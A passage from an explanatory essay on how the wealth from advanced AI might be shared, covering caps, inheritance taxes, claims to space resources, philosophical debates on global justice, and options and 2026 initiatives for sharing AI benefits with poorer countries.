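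Alexander would like to push AI companies back towards something like OpenAI's old profit cap. A hundredfold cap on every asset in the example would cut Ben to $10 million and the founder to $5 trillion, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Ana would gain only if someone distributed the other nine-tenths. That would give each adult $90 million, which would also return Ben to the $100 million he had before the cap.

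A ceiling on fortunes does more to limit the founder's power, but taking nearly all of one man's $50 trillion gives each adult only about $8,900. If the ceiling applied to the richest 5,600 adults, who hold about 3% of the world's wealth, each person would get almost $3 million. Trammell and Patel mention that permanently limiting the gap between the highest and the middle income could, in the long run, leave the future to whoever has the most children.

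An equal grant of shares is a form of universal basic capital. In the example, it costs Ben nothing because he owns exactly the average, while anyone richer pays and anyone poorer gains. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for a government to hand out shares rather than cash that people could use to buy their own: people might save too little, concentrated ownership is dangerous for everyone, and a state may be able to manage some investments more cheaply than millions of small owners. But the grant gives nothing directly to children born later, so their wealth would depend on what their parents left them.

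Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. They cite research finding that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing the living would. With a 90% tax and 30 years between deaths, the founder's family would still get richer in dollars if its wealth grew by more than about 8% a year. But if Ben's family's wealth grew at the same rate and they paid no tax, the founder's family would go from 500,000 times as rich as Ben's to 500 times as rich after three deaths.

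Mowshowitz objects that medicine may be so advanced that the very rich don't die, in which case the tax would raise nothing. The founder could also move his wealth. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If he puts all his new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of his capital as the first after about a decade if returns are 5%, but after only a year if they are 100%. He might eventually put his machines in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

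### Resources nobody owns yet

Dividing space equally is the only rule in the table that helps Ana without taking anything from Ben or the founder. If space is worth a thousand times as much as everything on Earth, the founder ends up 501 times as rich as Ana, even though he keeps his $50 trillion. Space could plausibly be worth that much in the very long run. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of world income, now about 5%, to approach 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

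No one has settled who may own these resources. The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies but doesn't address private property. The institute, which campaigns for space settlement, wants laws that would let permanent settlements claim the land around their bases and resell it. It argues that this would give people a reason to build there, but Ana, unlike the founder, can't afford a lunar base.

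Any such law needs a justification, since it also keeps everyone else out. Babie, in *Beautiful Craterfront Property for Sale!*, asks why it would be just for one person to have property in the Moon while others do not. Locke justified property by labour, and he counted the turf his servant cut and the grass his horse ate as his own. The founder could say the same about ground his robots dig. But with self-copying robots, he could claim a whole solar system before anyone else arrived, which would break Locke's condition that "enough, and as good" be left for others, including Ana.

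Whoever reaches the resources first might also take them by force. If the first project to build AGI did this, as in a speculative scenario in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, it would decide whether to share any of them. This is a reason to agree on rules before anyone can reach the resources, while nobody knows who will be first.

Early rules might be bad, so *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests making new institutions temporary unless governments vote to renew them. Its model is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms would expire helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

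Equal shares would also leave open what people could do with them. The founder could use his $50 trillion to buy other people's shares unless sales were banned, as *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes. A proposal in *Splitting the Sun Equally* would have each person assign their share of space to a project of their choice, without first turning it into money. Ana's share would then count for as much as the founder's, but she couldn't use it to pay for her own needs.

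Someone would have to enforce all this across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Punishing the aggressor would be nearly useless by then, so the essay proposes superintelligent surveillance on every probe from the start, which would make Ana's share depend on who programmed the probes.

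## What is owed to people in poorer countries?

Suppose Ana lives in Malawi and the founder of the AI company lives in California. The American government could tax the founder's $50 trillion, but a fund that paid only American citizens would leave Ana out. Her own government has no power to tax him. Whether she has any claim on the money depends on whether duties to share wealth stop at national borders.

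Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They mean technology that could change many aspects of life and create enormous value, so the claim wouldn't cover AI if AI turned out to be a disappointment. They accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, but not that inventors have an exclusive right to the benefits. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share, though they write in their own names.

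They give five arguments, because they think no single one of them covers every person and every technology.

### Rights to basic goods

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in the benefits of science. Latin American delegates championed it because they thought economic development depended on access to science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh start from the more basic idea that everyone has a right to goods such as food, health care, education and shelter. If people lack one of these, and a technology is necessary or the best feasible way to provide it, they have a claim to benefit from that technology. A drug that could stop an epidemic is a clear case. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that AI isn't yet necessary in this way for most of its uses.

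One objection is that securing people's rights is a job for governments, not companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a government fails, the duty passes to whoever can help, such as a richer country or the owners of the technology. They also discuss a theory on which everyone has these duties from the start. On this theory, each person or company may choose how to help, but should do at least a fair share, and perhaps more if others do nothing.

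This argument applies only until people have the basic goods. If Ana has enough to eat, a doctor, and a school for her children, the argument gives her no claim on the founder's money. But what counts as basic, like a sufficientarian's threshold, can change as technology improves. If AI made it cheap to cure most cancers, the right to health care might come to include the cure.

### Large benefits at small cost

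Some philosophers think everyone must always do whatever has the best results overall. This view would require AI companies to spread their benefits very widely, but many people find it far too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a weaker principle, that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if they can do it while sacrificing little.

Building advanced AI takes a huge amount of money and effort, however, so the cost may not be minor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge the cost relative to the good it does, which could be vast for billions of people. Judging cost this way comes close to bringing back the demanding theory. If giving away your life savings would save a hundred strangers, the cost is small relative to the benefit, but few people would call it minor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always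 matters.

It is better to separate the cost of building AI from the cost of sharing the proceeds. A founder with $50 trillion who gave away half would still have $25 trillion, so the sacrifice would be minor however hard he had worked. This argument for sharing is much weaker against a company that is still borrowing money to buy chips. It applies to anyone who can help, and it extends beyond basic needs, since greatly improving a comfortable person's life is also very good.

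### The luck of birthplace

A child in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as a child in a high-income country. Where output per person is below $1,000 a year, almost no one can earn the average income of a rich country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine these facts with Temkin's principle that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Since nobody chooses their birthplace, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that luckier people have a responsibility to help make things fairer.

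The case for sharing AI with poorer countries, rather than only sending them money, is that rich countries aren't sending enough and that access to earlier technologies such as electricity did a lot to determine which countries prospered.

A deeper objection is that an accident of birth might be bad luck without giving anyone a duty to correct it. Rawls is often cited as an opponent of such accidents, but *An Objection from Moral Arbitrariness* (2016), a class blog post, points out that on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's reading, Rawls did not object to lower prospects from birth simply because nobody chose them. The blogger thinks someone should make that objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that fairness matters a great deal in ordinary moral life, and add that a duty to share could have other grounds too. Their appeal to fairness won't persuade anyone who thinks we owe redress only to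 people we have wronged.

If the argument is sound, it applies as long as birthplace affects people's prospects, and it gets stronger as the gap in prospects grows. In some versions the duty falls mainly on states, while in others it extends to companies and individuals.

### Who deserves credit for AI?

Modern AI relies on logic that mathematicians such as Leibniz and Boole worked out long before electronic computers existed. It also relies on public universities, power grids, and a huge amount of writing by people who never worked for an AI company. No firm or country could have produced all of this alone.

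Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this creates a debt to the scientific tradition. People who draw on the common stock of knowledge should add to it, and companies that make fortunes from it should do more than publish their research, which may be dangerous to publish. They could pay for health and education, since many people who would have become inventors grow up without the means. There is also a debt to the people who support the industry now, including miners who dig up rare minerals for it, teachers who train its future engineers, and taxpayers who fund the research behind it. Their wages and public services may not compensate them fairly.

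Nozick argued that you don't owe anything for a benefit you never asked for. If your neighbours plant a beautiful front garden, you don't owe them for enjoying it as you walk past. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it, which is more like picking the flowers and selling bouquets. But picking flowers leaves fewer for others, whereas a company that uses Boole's logic leaves just as much of it for everyone else. So the reply gives a reason to think the companies should contribute, but it doesn't show that they have taken anything away from anyone. Illustrators have a stronger complaint than logicians if an AI system was trained on their pictures and they then lost customers to it.

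The size of the debt is also hard to determine. AI would be impossible without mathematics, but also without chips and engineers. If each input gets credit for everything that would be impossible without it, each gets credit for the whole. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that larger contributions may deserve larger returns and that every contributor should get something, but they don't specify an amount. If a company with profits of $1 trillion a year decided that it owed a tenth of this to humanity in general, an equal share for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would be about $12 a year.

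It also isn't obvious that everybody contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention farmers, young children, and people on remote islands as possible exceptions, but reply that nobody can trace contributions person by person, so the best practical way to pay the debt is to benefit everyone. This is a good reason for a company to include the islanders, but it doesn't prove that islanders who contributed nothing have a right to the money. A premise from the 18th-century writer Thomas Paine could fill that gap. He held that the uncultivated earth belongs to everyone, in which case a company that uses its minerals may owe all of us a payment.

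The debt to people who contributed to the common stock continues after their basic needs are met, because it is based on their contribution rather than their need. Everyone who profits from the common stock owes this debt, above all the technology companies.

### Unjust economic rules

Within a country, people cooperate under laws that they can't easily escape and that shape their whole lives. Many philosophers think this is why a country's institutions have to be fair. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy has the same features and so has to meet some standard of justice too. They think it fails even a modest one, since 650 million people are hungry and poor nutrition has stunted the growth of 150 million children. The causes they list include trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones, and the *resource privilege*, the international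 practice of letting whoever controls a country sell its oil and minerals, however they came to power.

The natural remedy for bad trade rules is better rules, which AI companies don't write. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that rich states should act first, but they think AI companies also have a duty to act, because the companies profit from the system and control an unusually powerful means of raising living standards. They hold that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, and that the powerful have more of this responsibility.

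How much is owed under this argument depends on the standard of justice. If the world economy only has to secure a minimum for everyone, the duty ends once everyone has that minimum. If global inequality has to benefit the world's worst-off people, no fixed minimum is enough.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that, in a world like ours, everyone has a claim to a significant benefit that they can actually use. A free AI tutor, for example, doesn't help someone without internet access. They are flexible about how people receive the benefit. They think ordinary sales might be enough if prices don't exclude too many people, but doubt that markets alone would be enough for AI.

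### Justice among fellow citizens

Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) defends a much narrower view. *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, a critical response, sums up his thesis as the claim that there is no justice outside the state. He thinks inequality within a country needs a special justification because citizens have to obey the law and the government makes it in their name. If American law leaves one American far richer than another, the poorer one can ask why she should accept a system she is partly responsible for, but Ana, in Malawi, can't.

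According to *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), course notes from Pomona College, Nagel thinks that when American border guards turn away a Malawian, the United States owes her no justification for the inequality between her and Americans, so long as it doesn't violate rights she would have even if there were no states. The notes raise good objections. It isn't clear why being responsible for a law should make unequal luck matter. And if responsibility is what counts, people in a dictatorship seem to have a weaker claim to equality than people in a democracy, which looks perverse.

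Rawls confined his difference principle to the institutions of a single society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains his defense of this in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. He argued that if two well-run countries make different decisions about saving or population and one ends up richer, making the richer country compensate the other would disrespect those decisions.

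AGI could undermine that factual premise. If full automation ended catch-up growth, as Trammell and Patel expect, a country with excellent institutions could stay behind indefinitely because it owned few machines when the transition began. Its citizens' decisions would explain much less of its position than Rawls assumed.

David Miller defends borders on the basis of nationality. In *Justice for Earthlings*, Miller (2013) argues that principles of justice always grow out of particular social contexts, so justice between countries differs from justice within them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this tradition as holding that people need particular communities to flourish, and that those communities need members who put one another first. Miller could still say that the founder owes something to Ana, but more to other Americans.

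### Can justice extend across borders?

In the 1970s, Charles Beitz replied to Rawls that countries depend on one another so much that the world economy is a system of cooperation. He argued that people who had to choose principles of justice without knowing their nationality would apply them to the whole world. Inequality between countries would then be just only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

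Brian Barry objected that trade doesn't turn strangers into members of one society. Prehistoric people traded pottery and weapons over long distances, and nobody thinks that made them a single cooperative enterprise. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel point out that modern trade comes with rules that are hard to refuse. A country could leave the World Trade Organization, but it might lose access to the markets it depends on, so its citizens are subject to rules imposed from outside. Even so, Cohen and Sabel think this creates weaker duties than those within a state.

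Thomas Pogge first argued that nationality is an accident of birth like race or social class, so liberals who reject other inherited privileges should also reject those that come with nationality. He later argued that rich countries actively harm the poor. Rich countries will buy a country's resources from whoever holds power there, and this "resource privilege" gives would-be dictators a reason to seize power. If Pogge is right, even someone who denies any duty to share wealth should object, because most people accept a duty not to harm.

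Pogge's critics question whether these international rules cause poverty. Mathias Risse notes that most people throughout history were very poor, so contact with rich countries may have made the poor better off than they would have been without it. Pogge answers that the rules should be compared with feasible alternatives that would leave far fewer people in severe poverty. Development economists disagree about how much the rules matter compared with causes such as geography and domestic politics.

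Simon Caney thinks the argument doesn't need shared institutions. He imagines two societies that know about each other but have never had contact, one prosperous and the other extremely poor. Two people, one from each society, have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard, but one has far more. Caney can't see how that could be fair.

Caney's opponents offer a counterexample. Suppose the world is perfectly just, and then the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Every Atlantean has a few diamonds and is therefore much richer than the average person. On Caney's view, the Atlanteans would have to share their diamonds with everyone else simply because the two groups have discovered each other. Many people find that hard to believe. But in Caney's example one side is desperately poor, while in the Atlantis example both sides are doing fine. Our reactions may differ because much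 of our response to Caney's example is a response to need.

### What the narrower view still requires

Nagel accepts that we owe help to people who face starvation or an early death from an easily preventable disease, though he considers this a duty of humanitarianism rather than justice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin their argument from human rights by quoting him on this duty.

Rawls argues that well-run countries must help societies that are too poor or badly organised to govern themselves decently. The duty ends once those societies can do so, even if they are still much poorer than the countries that helped them. He also objects to inequality between countries when it stops them from dealing with one another as equals, for instance in treaty negotiations.

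Other papers conclude from similar premises that slightly more is owed. *Global Justice in a Globalizing World* argues that a coercive international order is legitimate only if the people under it are able to reject its claims, and that people who can't meet their basic needs can't do that. *Global and Local Justice* calls for concern for other people's suffering and respect for a few widely shared moral principles, and leaves anything more ambitious for later.

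Even this would be a large change from the present. One person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. Giving each of them another $3 a day would cost about $900 billion a year, or less than 1% of world output. Rawls doubted that money would be the main remedy, because a country with a failing government might need advice and better institutions more. But neither his theory nor Nagel's can justify a transition in which the world becomes many times richer and these people stay as poor as they are.

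### A test case with two countries

Suppose countries X and Y have equal populations. People in X have incomes of 1,000 each. People in Y have 100 each, and 80 is enough for a decent life. Y has been getting richer by making clothes and answering phones for customers in X.

X then builds AGI with its own money, and everyone there ends up with an income of 100,000. Its robots make the clothes and answer the phones, so Y's export industries are no longer needed. Y's workers start producing things for one another, and free AI software makes them productive enough to keep their incomes at 100.

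On Nagel's view, X owes Y nothing, because everyone in Y has enough and the two countries don't share a government. Rawls would agree as long as Y still ran itself decently and X didn't use its wealth to dictate treaties. Y also has no claim under Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from basic rights, because nobody there is below 80.

Their argument from the luck of birthplace, by contrast, supports sharing. People in X used to be 10 times as rich as people in Y and are now 1,000 times as rich, only because of where they were born. The argument from large benefits at small cost also supports sharing, because X could double every income in Y by giving up 0.1% of its own. X paid for its own research but used mathematics it didn't invent, so Y may have some claim on behalf of the people who invented it.

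If trade creates the duty to share, as Beitz argues, a rich country can reduce what it owes a poorer one by no longer needing its trade, just when the poorer country loses its best chance of catching up. Beitz's defenders could reply that the two countries still have ties, such as patents and border controls, or that past trade created obligations that remain. Caney's argument avoids this problem because the duty he defends doesn't depend on contact between countries.

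Now suppose that Y supplied some of what went into the AGI. X used Y's writing as training data, bought Y's minerals for its chips, and hired annotators in Y to label the examples AI systems learn from. X might say that it has already paid, and that a farmer who sells flour to a bakery doesn't get a share of the bakery's profits.

This is a reasonable answer to an annotator who chose the job over other good ones. It is less convincing if her only alternative was hunger, and it doesn't work for the writing if X copied it without asking or paying. For the minerals, it depends on who sold them. If a general seized power in Y, sold its cobalt and kept the money, then on the philosopher Leif Wenar's view the cobalt belonged to the people of Y, and X has never paid them. Nozick's requirement that property have a clean history supports the same conclusion.

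Y could make these complaints without any theory of global equality, but they might entitle it only to a fair price for what it supplied. To justify a share of the 100,000, Y needs Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's further claim that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should share fairly in what it produces. Even then, a third country that supplied no data, minerals or labour would gain nothing from Y's argument, so the argument can't show that everyone in the world has a claim.

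### Harm, a minimum and a share of the gains

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "X owes something to Y" can mean that X must not harm Y, that X must bring people in Y up to a minimum, or that X must share its gains. The amount owed differs greatly between these meanings. Suppose AI medicine has raised the cost of a decent life from 80 to 150, and a fair share for Y is a tenth of X's gains since before AGI.

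| X's duty | Payment per person in Y if X's income is 100,000 | Payment if X's income doubles to 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to harm Y | 0, if X has done Y no wrong | 0 |
| To bring people in Y up to the minimum of 150 | 50 | 50 |
| To share a tenth of its gains | 9,900 | 19,900 |

The harm to Y is zero if we compare its position with its past. But if exports would have raised its incomes by 5% a year, people there would have had 432 each after 30 years, which is 332 more than they have. That is a real loss, though probably not a wrong, since X never had a duty to keep buying clothes. If X also stopped Y from buying the chips it needed to build AI of its own, Y would have a much better case that X had harmed it.

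The minimum costs X 0.05% of its income at first and 0.025% once its income doubles. X could meet this duty in full while the gap between X and Y widened every year. A duty to share gains would make Y richer whenever X got richer, even after everyone in Y had enough.

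## How could AI's benefits be shared across borders?

Suppose the United States accepts that it owes something to Ana in Malawi and sets aside $1 billion for people like her. It could give about 4.2 million people $240 each in cash, or buy each of them a year of ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month everywhere in early 2025. Or it could pay for the computing power to train one very large AI model in a poorer country.

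*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit sharing into sharing money, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing the resources needed to build them. Some people who favour sharing want poor countries to grow faster, others want those countries to control their own technology, and some governments mainly want allies.

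### Money

A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, which is at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country (at most $1,145). Someone given $240 in cash could buy the subscription or spend the money on something she wants more, such as mending her roof. Cash is therefore at least as useful to her as a subscription at the same price.

Sending money abroad costs the giver the full amount plus the expense of delivering it. A government could raise its foreign aid as AI made the country richer, or several governments and companies could pay into a global fund. Dennis and colleagues also describe a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends abroad. The fund's income would probably rise when AI was disrupting the most jobs.

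When payments are large, it matters who receives them. In the example of countries X and Y, people in Y earned 100 each, and a tenth of X's gains came to 9,900 for each of them. If X paid Y's government, whoever ran that government would control 99% of the country's income, which would give a general a strong reason to seize power. If X paid people in Y directly, foreigners would decide how to distribute nearly all of Y's income.

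Export controls can block a country from buying AI technology even when it has the money. Under the American chip controls of November 2026, a Malaysian firm that can afford advanced chips still needs the US government's permission to import them. And a country that lives on payments from another depends on that country's voters continuing to approve them.

### Access to finished systems

Giving someone free access to AI can cost a company much less than the price of a subscription. If a year's subscription sells for $240 but answering Ana's questions for that year costs $60, giving her the subscription costs the company $60. When chips are scarce, though, the real cost is the revenue from paying customers it has to turn away to serve her.

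AI companies can charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although people in rich countries may disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments can subsidise access to AI, as donors subsidise vaccines through the international alliance Gavi. Developers can release models for anyone to download, which removes the access fee, but users must still pay for the computers that run them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" to serve groups that private developers neglect, partly because companies protecting their secrets may not give outsiders deep access to their models.

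These measures may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, an objection that Dennis and colleagues take seriously. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models has fallen quickly. But downloads don't show how many people benefited. A study of sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of people in cities had internet access, compared with 12% in rural areas.

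Language is another obstacle, since a free AI doctor is of little use to patients if it mishears most of what they say. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation report finding that leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language.

Access can also end suddenly. A ministry whose hospitals depend on a foreign model may have no substitute if the provider withdraws it, and the provider's government could threaten to cut off access to win concessions on unrelated issues.

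### The means to build AI

A country that can build its own systems can decide what they do. Nigeria, for instance, has N-ATLAS, an open-source model for several languages. Developers in a poor country may also care more than a Californian company about a local crop disease, or about making a system work where the internet is unreliable.

Computing power is the most expensive resource. The computing power to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and for Google's Gemini Ultra it cost an estimated $191 million. Dennis and colleagues expected that a single training run might cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Few poor countries could make good use of that much computing power, but adapting an existing model takes far less. Donors could provide cloud credits, or several countries could share a pool of machines, as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN.

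Chips are of little use without people who know how to use them, and those people can move abroad. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, while top researchers at leading companies could earn over $1 million a year. A training programme in Malawi could end up training workers for companies in California unless it also created good jobs in Malawi. Data is cheaper to share, and Cohere's Aya project has collected it in dozens of underrepresented languages, but using it also requires engineers and computers.

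Legal limits have also hindered past technology sharing. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism was meant to help poorer countries cut emissions, but many of its green technology transfers came with strict intellectual property clauses, and recipients struggled to adapt the technology to local conditions.

Whoever shares chips has fewer left and may create a competitor. If sharing slowed research at the leading companies, it could also delay medicines and other advances that would eventually have reached the recipients. The greater worry is misuse, since the shared chips could train a model that helps someone carry out cyberattacks or design a biological weapon. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that countries may find it harder to agree on responsible uses as more of them gain large amounts of computing power.

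### What can the giver take back?

Suppose Malawi receives help for five years and then quarrels with the United States. Or suppose relations stay good, but a criminal group in Malawi starts misusing what the country received.

| What the giver shares | After a quarrel | After misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Payments stop, but Malawi keeps what it has bought | The giver can stop future payments |
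| Online access to a model | Access ends at once | The provider can block the group |
| A downloadable model | Existing copies keep working | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Cloud computing credits | Access ends at once | The provider can stop the work, if it notices |
| Chips | The machines keep running until they wear out | Someone has to seize them or have a way to disable them |

A provider that shares AI through online access can switch it off at any time. This makes online access the safest option against criminal misuse, but among the worst for a country such as Malawi if a dispute arises. If the model can be downloaded, Malawi can keep using it during a dispute, but the provider can't stop criminals from using it either. A provider therefore can't promise Malawi that it will never cut off a system and also keep the power to stop any dangerous use of it.

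One way to soften this conflict is to let someone other than the provider decide whether to cut off access. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) recommends shared infrastructure, binding access rights, and clauses that guarantee continued service. A contract could, for example, let the provider block a particular user for misuse but require a joint board's agreement before cutting off a whole country.

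The conflict also matters much less for some systems than for others. A tool that identifies diseased maize would be of little use to a terrorist, so a donor can give it away permanently. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tools like this and with internet connections, which are useful even if AI turns out to be less beneficial than expected.

### The Oxford Martin framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains and opportunities, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, transfers of technology and skills, and *non-proliferation*, which means preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A programme that gave every country an equal ability to make biological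 weapons would therefore fail the framework's standard, even if it divided everything else fairly.

This suggests sharing different systems in different ways. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) presents ideas from a workshop that fed into the framework, including a public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payments system. It would offer small, efficient models and datasets in many languages, which countries could adapt for health, farming and education. India's national supercomputers could host the first hub, provide computing credits, and train developers from partner countries.

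For technology that companies own, the workshop recommended patent pools, in which several owners license their inventions together, as they have done to help spread life-saving medicines. It also recommended open licences with safeguards, and a review, led by researchers from poorer countries, of AI's actual effects. The review could examine biometric surveillance and the exploitation of data workers, which may worry people in those countries more than the dangers American officials talk about.

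The most capable systems need tighter control. *Voice and Access in AI*, an earlier paper on the same problem, considers options from building national models to *structured access*, where people use a model through an interface its developer controls. The developer can then watch for misuse and limit how far users modify the model. Cloud companies could check whether anyone is using donated computing power to train a high-risk model. Controls built into the chips might do more, but Dennis and colleagues say these need much more research.

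These measures protect people from misuse, but Malawi would still depend on the developer for the best systems. Somebody also has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. If the leading states decide, they will be tempted to restrict anything that would help a competitor. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a warning, because countries without nuclear weapons accepted its limits for the sake of safety, and the lasting inequality it created has become increasingly contentious.

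### Would sharing entrench the leaders?

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) predicts that sharing will strengthen the United States and China if current trends continue. Both countries treat AI as a matter of national security, so they have reasons to favour allies and attach conditions. Other rich countries play a smaller role in supplying AI than in providing foreign aid, so a poor country that dislikes the terms has fewer alternatives. The paper cites a precedent in global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but usually haven't received the resulting products, such as those used in pandemics.

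Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state might restrict exports of a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for a deal that preserved its lead. The recipient would be better off than under the restrictions but worse off than if they had never been imposed.

Defenders of sharing by leading states can reply that nobody else has as much to share, and that governments are more likely to keep funding something that serves their own interests. *Sharing the AI Windfall* makes a strategic case for American sharing and distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. If American rivalry with China brings an AI health service to Malawi ten years earlier, patients gain whatever the motive. This argument is strong when the alternative is no service at all, but weaker if accepting the service means giving up the chance to build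 or buy another.

Wiaterek and Snoeij would prefer that poorer countries bargain for better terms. India might be able to, because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. Malawi can't do this alone, but it might as part of a regional group. Poorer countries have had little say so far. The UN examined seven recent non-UN international agreements and initiatives on AI and found that the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries belonged to none.

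Middle powers might also become an alternative source of AI models. A memo published by the Paris Peace Forum argues that countries outside the United States and China could still afford to train leading models if they pooled their resources, though not for much longer. If they did, Malawi would have another supplier, though not necessarily a more generous one.

### What exists in 2026

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a fund to provide skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Anews, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). The summit also held a session on paying for fairer access to computing power (Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding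 for Equitable Compute Access*). The Oxford workshop had asked India to include a commitment to open models and representative datasets in the summit's final declaration.

According to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, a UN-promoted network for building AI skills started in Geneva in July 2026, around the time of the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that China's rival project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched the same month with 29 signatory countries.

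The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. Eight months later, UNDP sent a delegation to the bank's headquarters to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the initiative will start with five countries.

| Programme | Sum | What the sum represents |
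|---|---|---|
| UN global AI fund | $3 billion | A target that Guterres set in 2026 |
| Microsoft and G42's digital programme in Kenya | $1 billion | A company plan announced in 2024 |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | A government pledge from 2024 |
| AI for development in Africa, from Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners | £80 million | A joint commitment from 2023 |
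| US export bank financing for poorer countries to buy American AI | Nearly $8 million | Financing authorised between January 2020 and September 2023 |

None of these sums measures money that anyone has received. The export bank's figure comes closest, but it is the smallest, and the money helps poorer countries buy American products.

Microsoft's plan for Kenya includes a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers, but most company programmes are narrower. Some AI developers offer special access and support to organisations using AI for social good. In September 2026, technology companies, governments and charities met in New York, where they discussed local skills and shared infrastructure, according to Gulf News. At the end of the meeting, two foundations agreed to explore ways of helping communities adopt AI.

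Most shared computing schemes are in rich countries. The United States and Britain are building pools of computing power for their own researchers, and the Paris Peace Forum puts the European Union's existing and planned AI computing centres at over €20 billion. A global version remains a proposal. Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* describes a panel that discussed what a global scheme could learn from Gavi, the vaccine alliance, including the need for steady funding. In November 2026, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposed controlled flows of computing power to developing countries, along with AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks.

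All this is small beside commercial investment. Venture capitalists put $258.7 billion into AI in 2025, so even a fully paid $3 billion fund would equal just over 1% of that year's total. About three-quarters of the data-centre capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025 was in the United States, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

### The record on foreign aid

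Rich countries have made similar promises before. The UN has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but the target is not legally enforceable. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023, and conclude that poorer countries would have good reason to doubt new promises about AI.

But the same percentage would provide much more after a successful transition. If country X, with an income of 100,000 per person, gave 0.7% of it to Y, each person in Y would receive 700, which is 14 times the 50 they needed to reach the minimum in the earlier example. Even a tenth of the UN target would give them 70 each, which is still enough to reach the minimum.

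So X could easily afford an adequate payment, but Y couldn't rely on it. Y could lose a yearly payment after a single election in X, though a fund that owned shares in X's companies would be harder to cut off, as shares are within one country. The risk grows the longer the payments last. If people in Y got used to incomes of 800 and gave up their old trades, losing the payments could leave them with less than the 100 they started with.

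## What have AI companies promised to share, and do the promises bind?

In the example of countries X and Y, voters in X could end a yearly payment to Y in a single election. A company can bind itself more firmly, because a court may enforce a contract long after the directors who signed it have left. Some people therefore want AI companies to promise part of their future profits now, while the promise still costs little.

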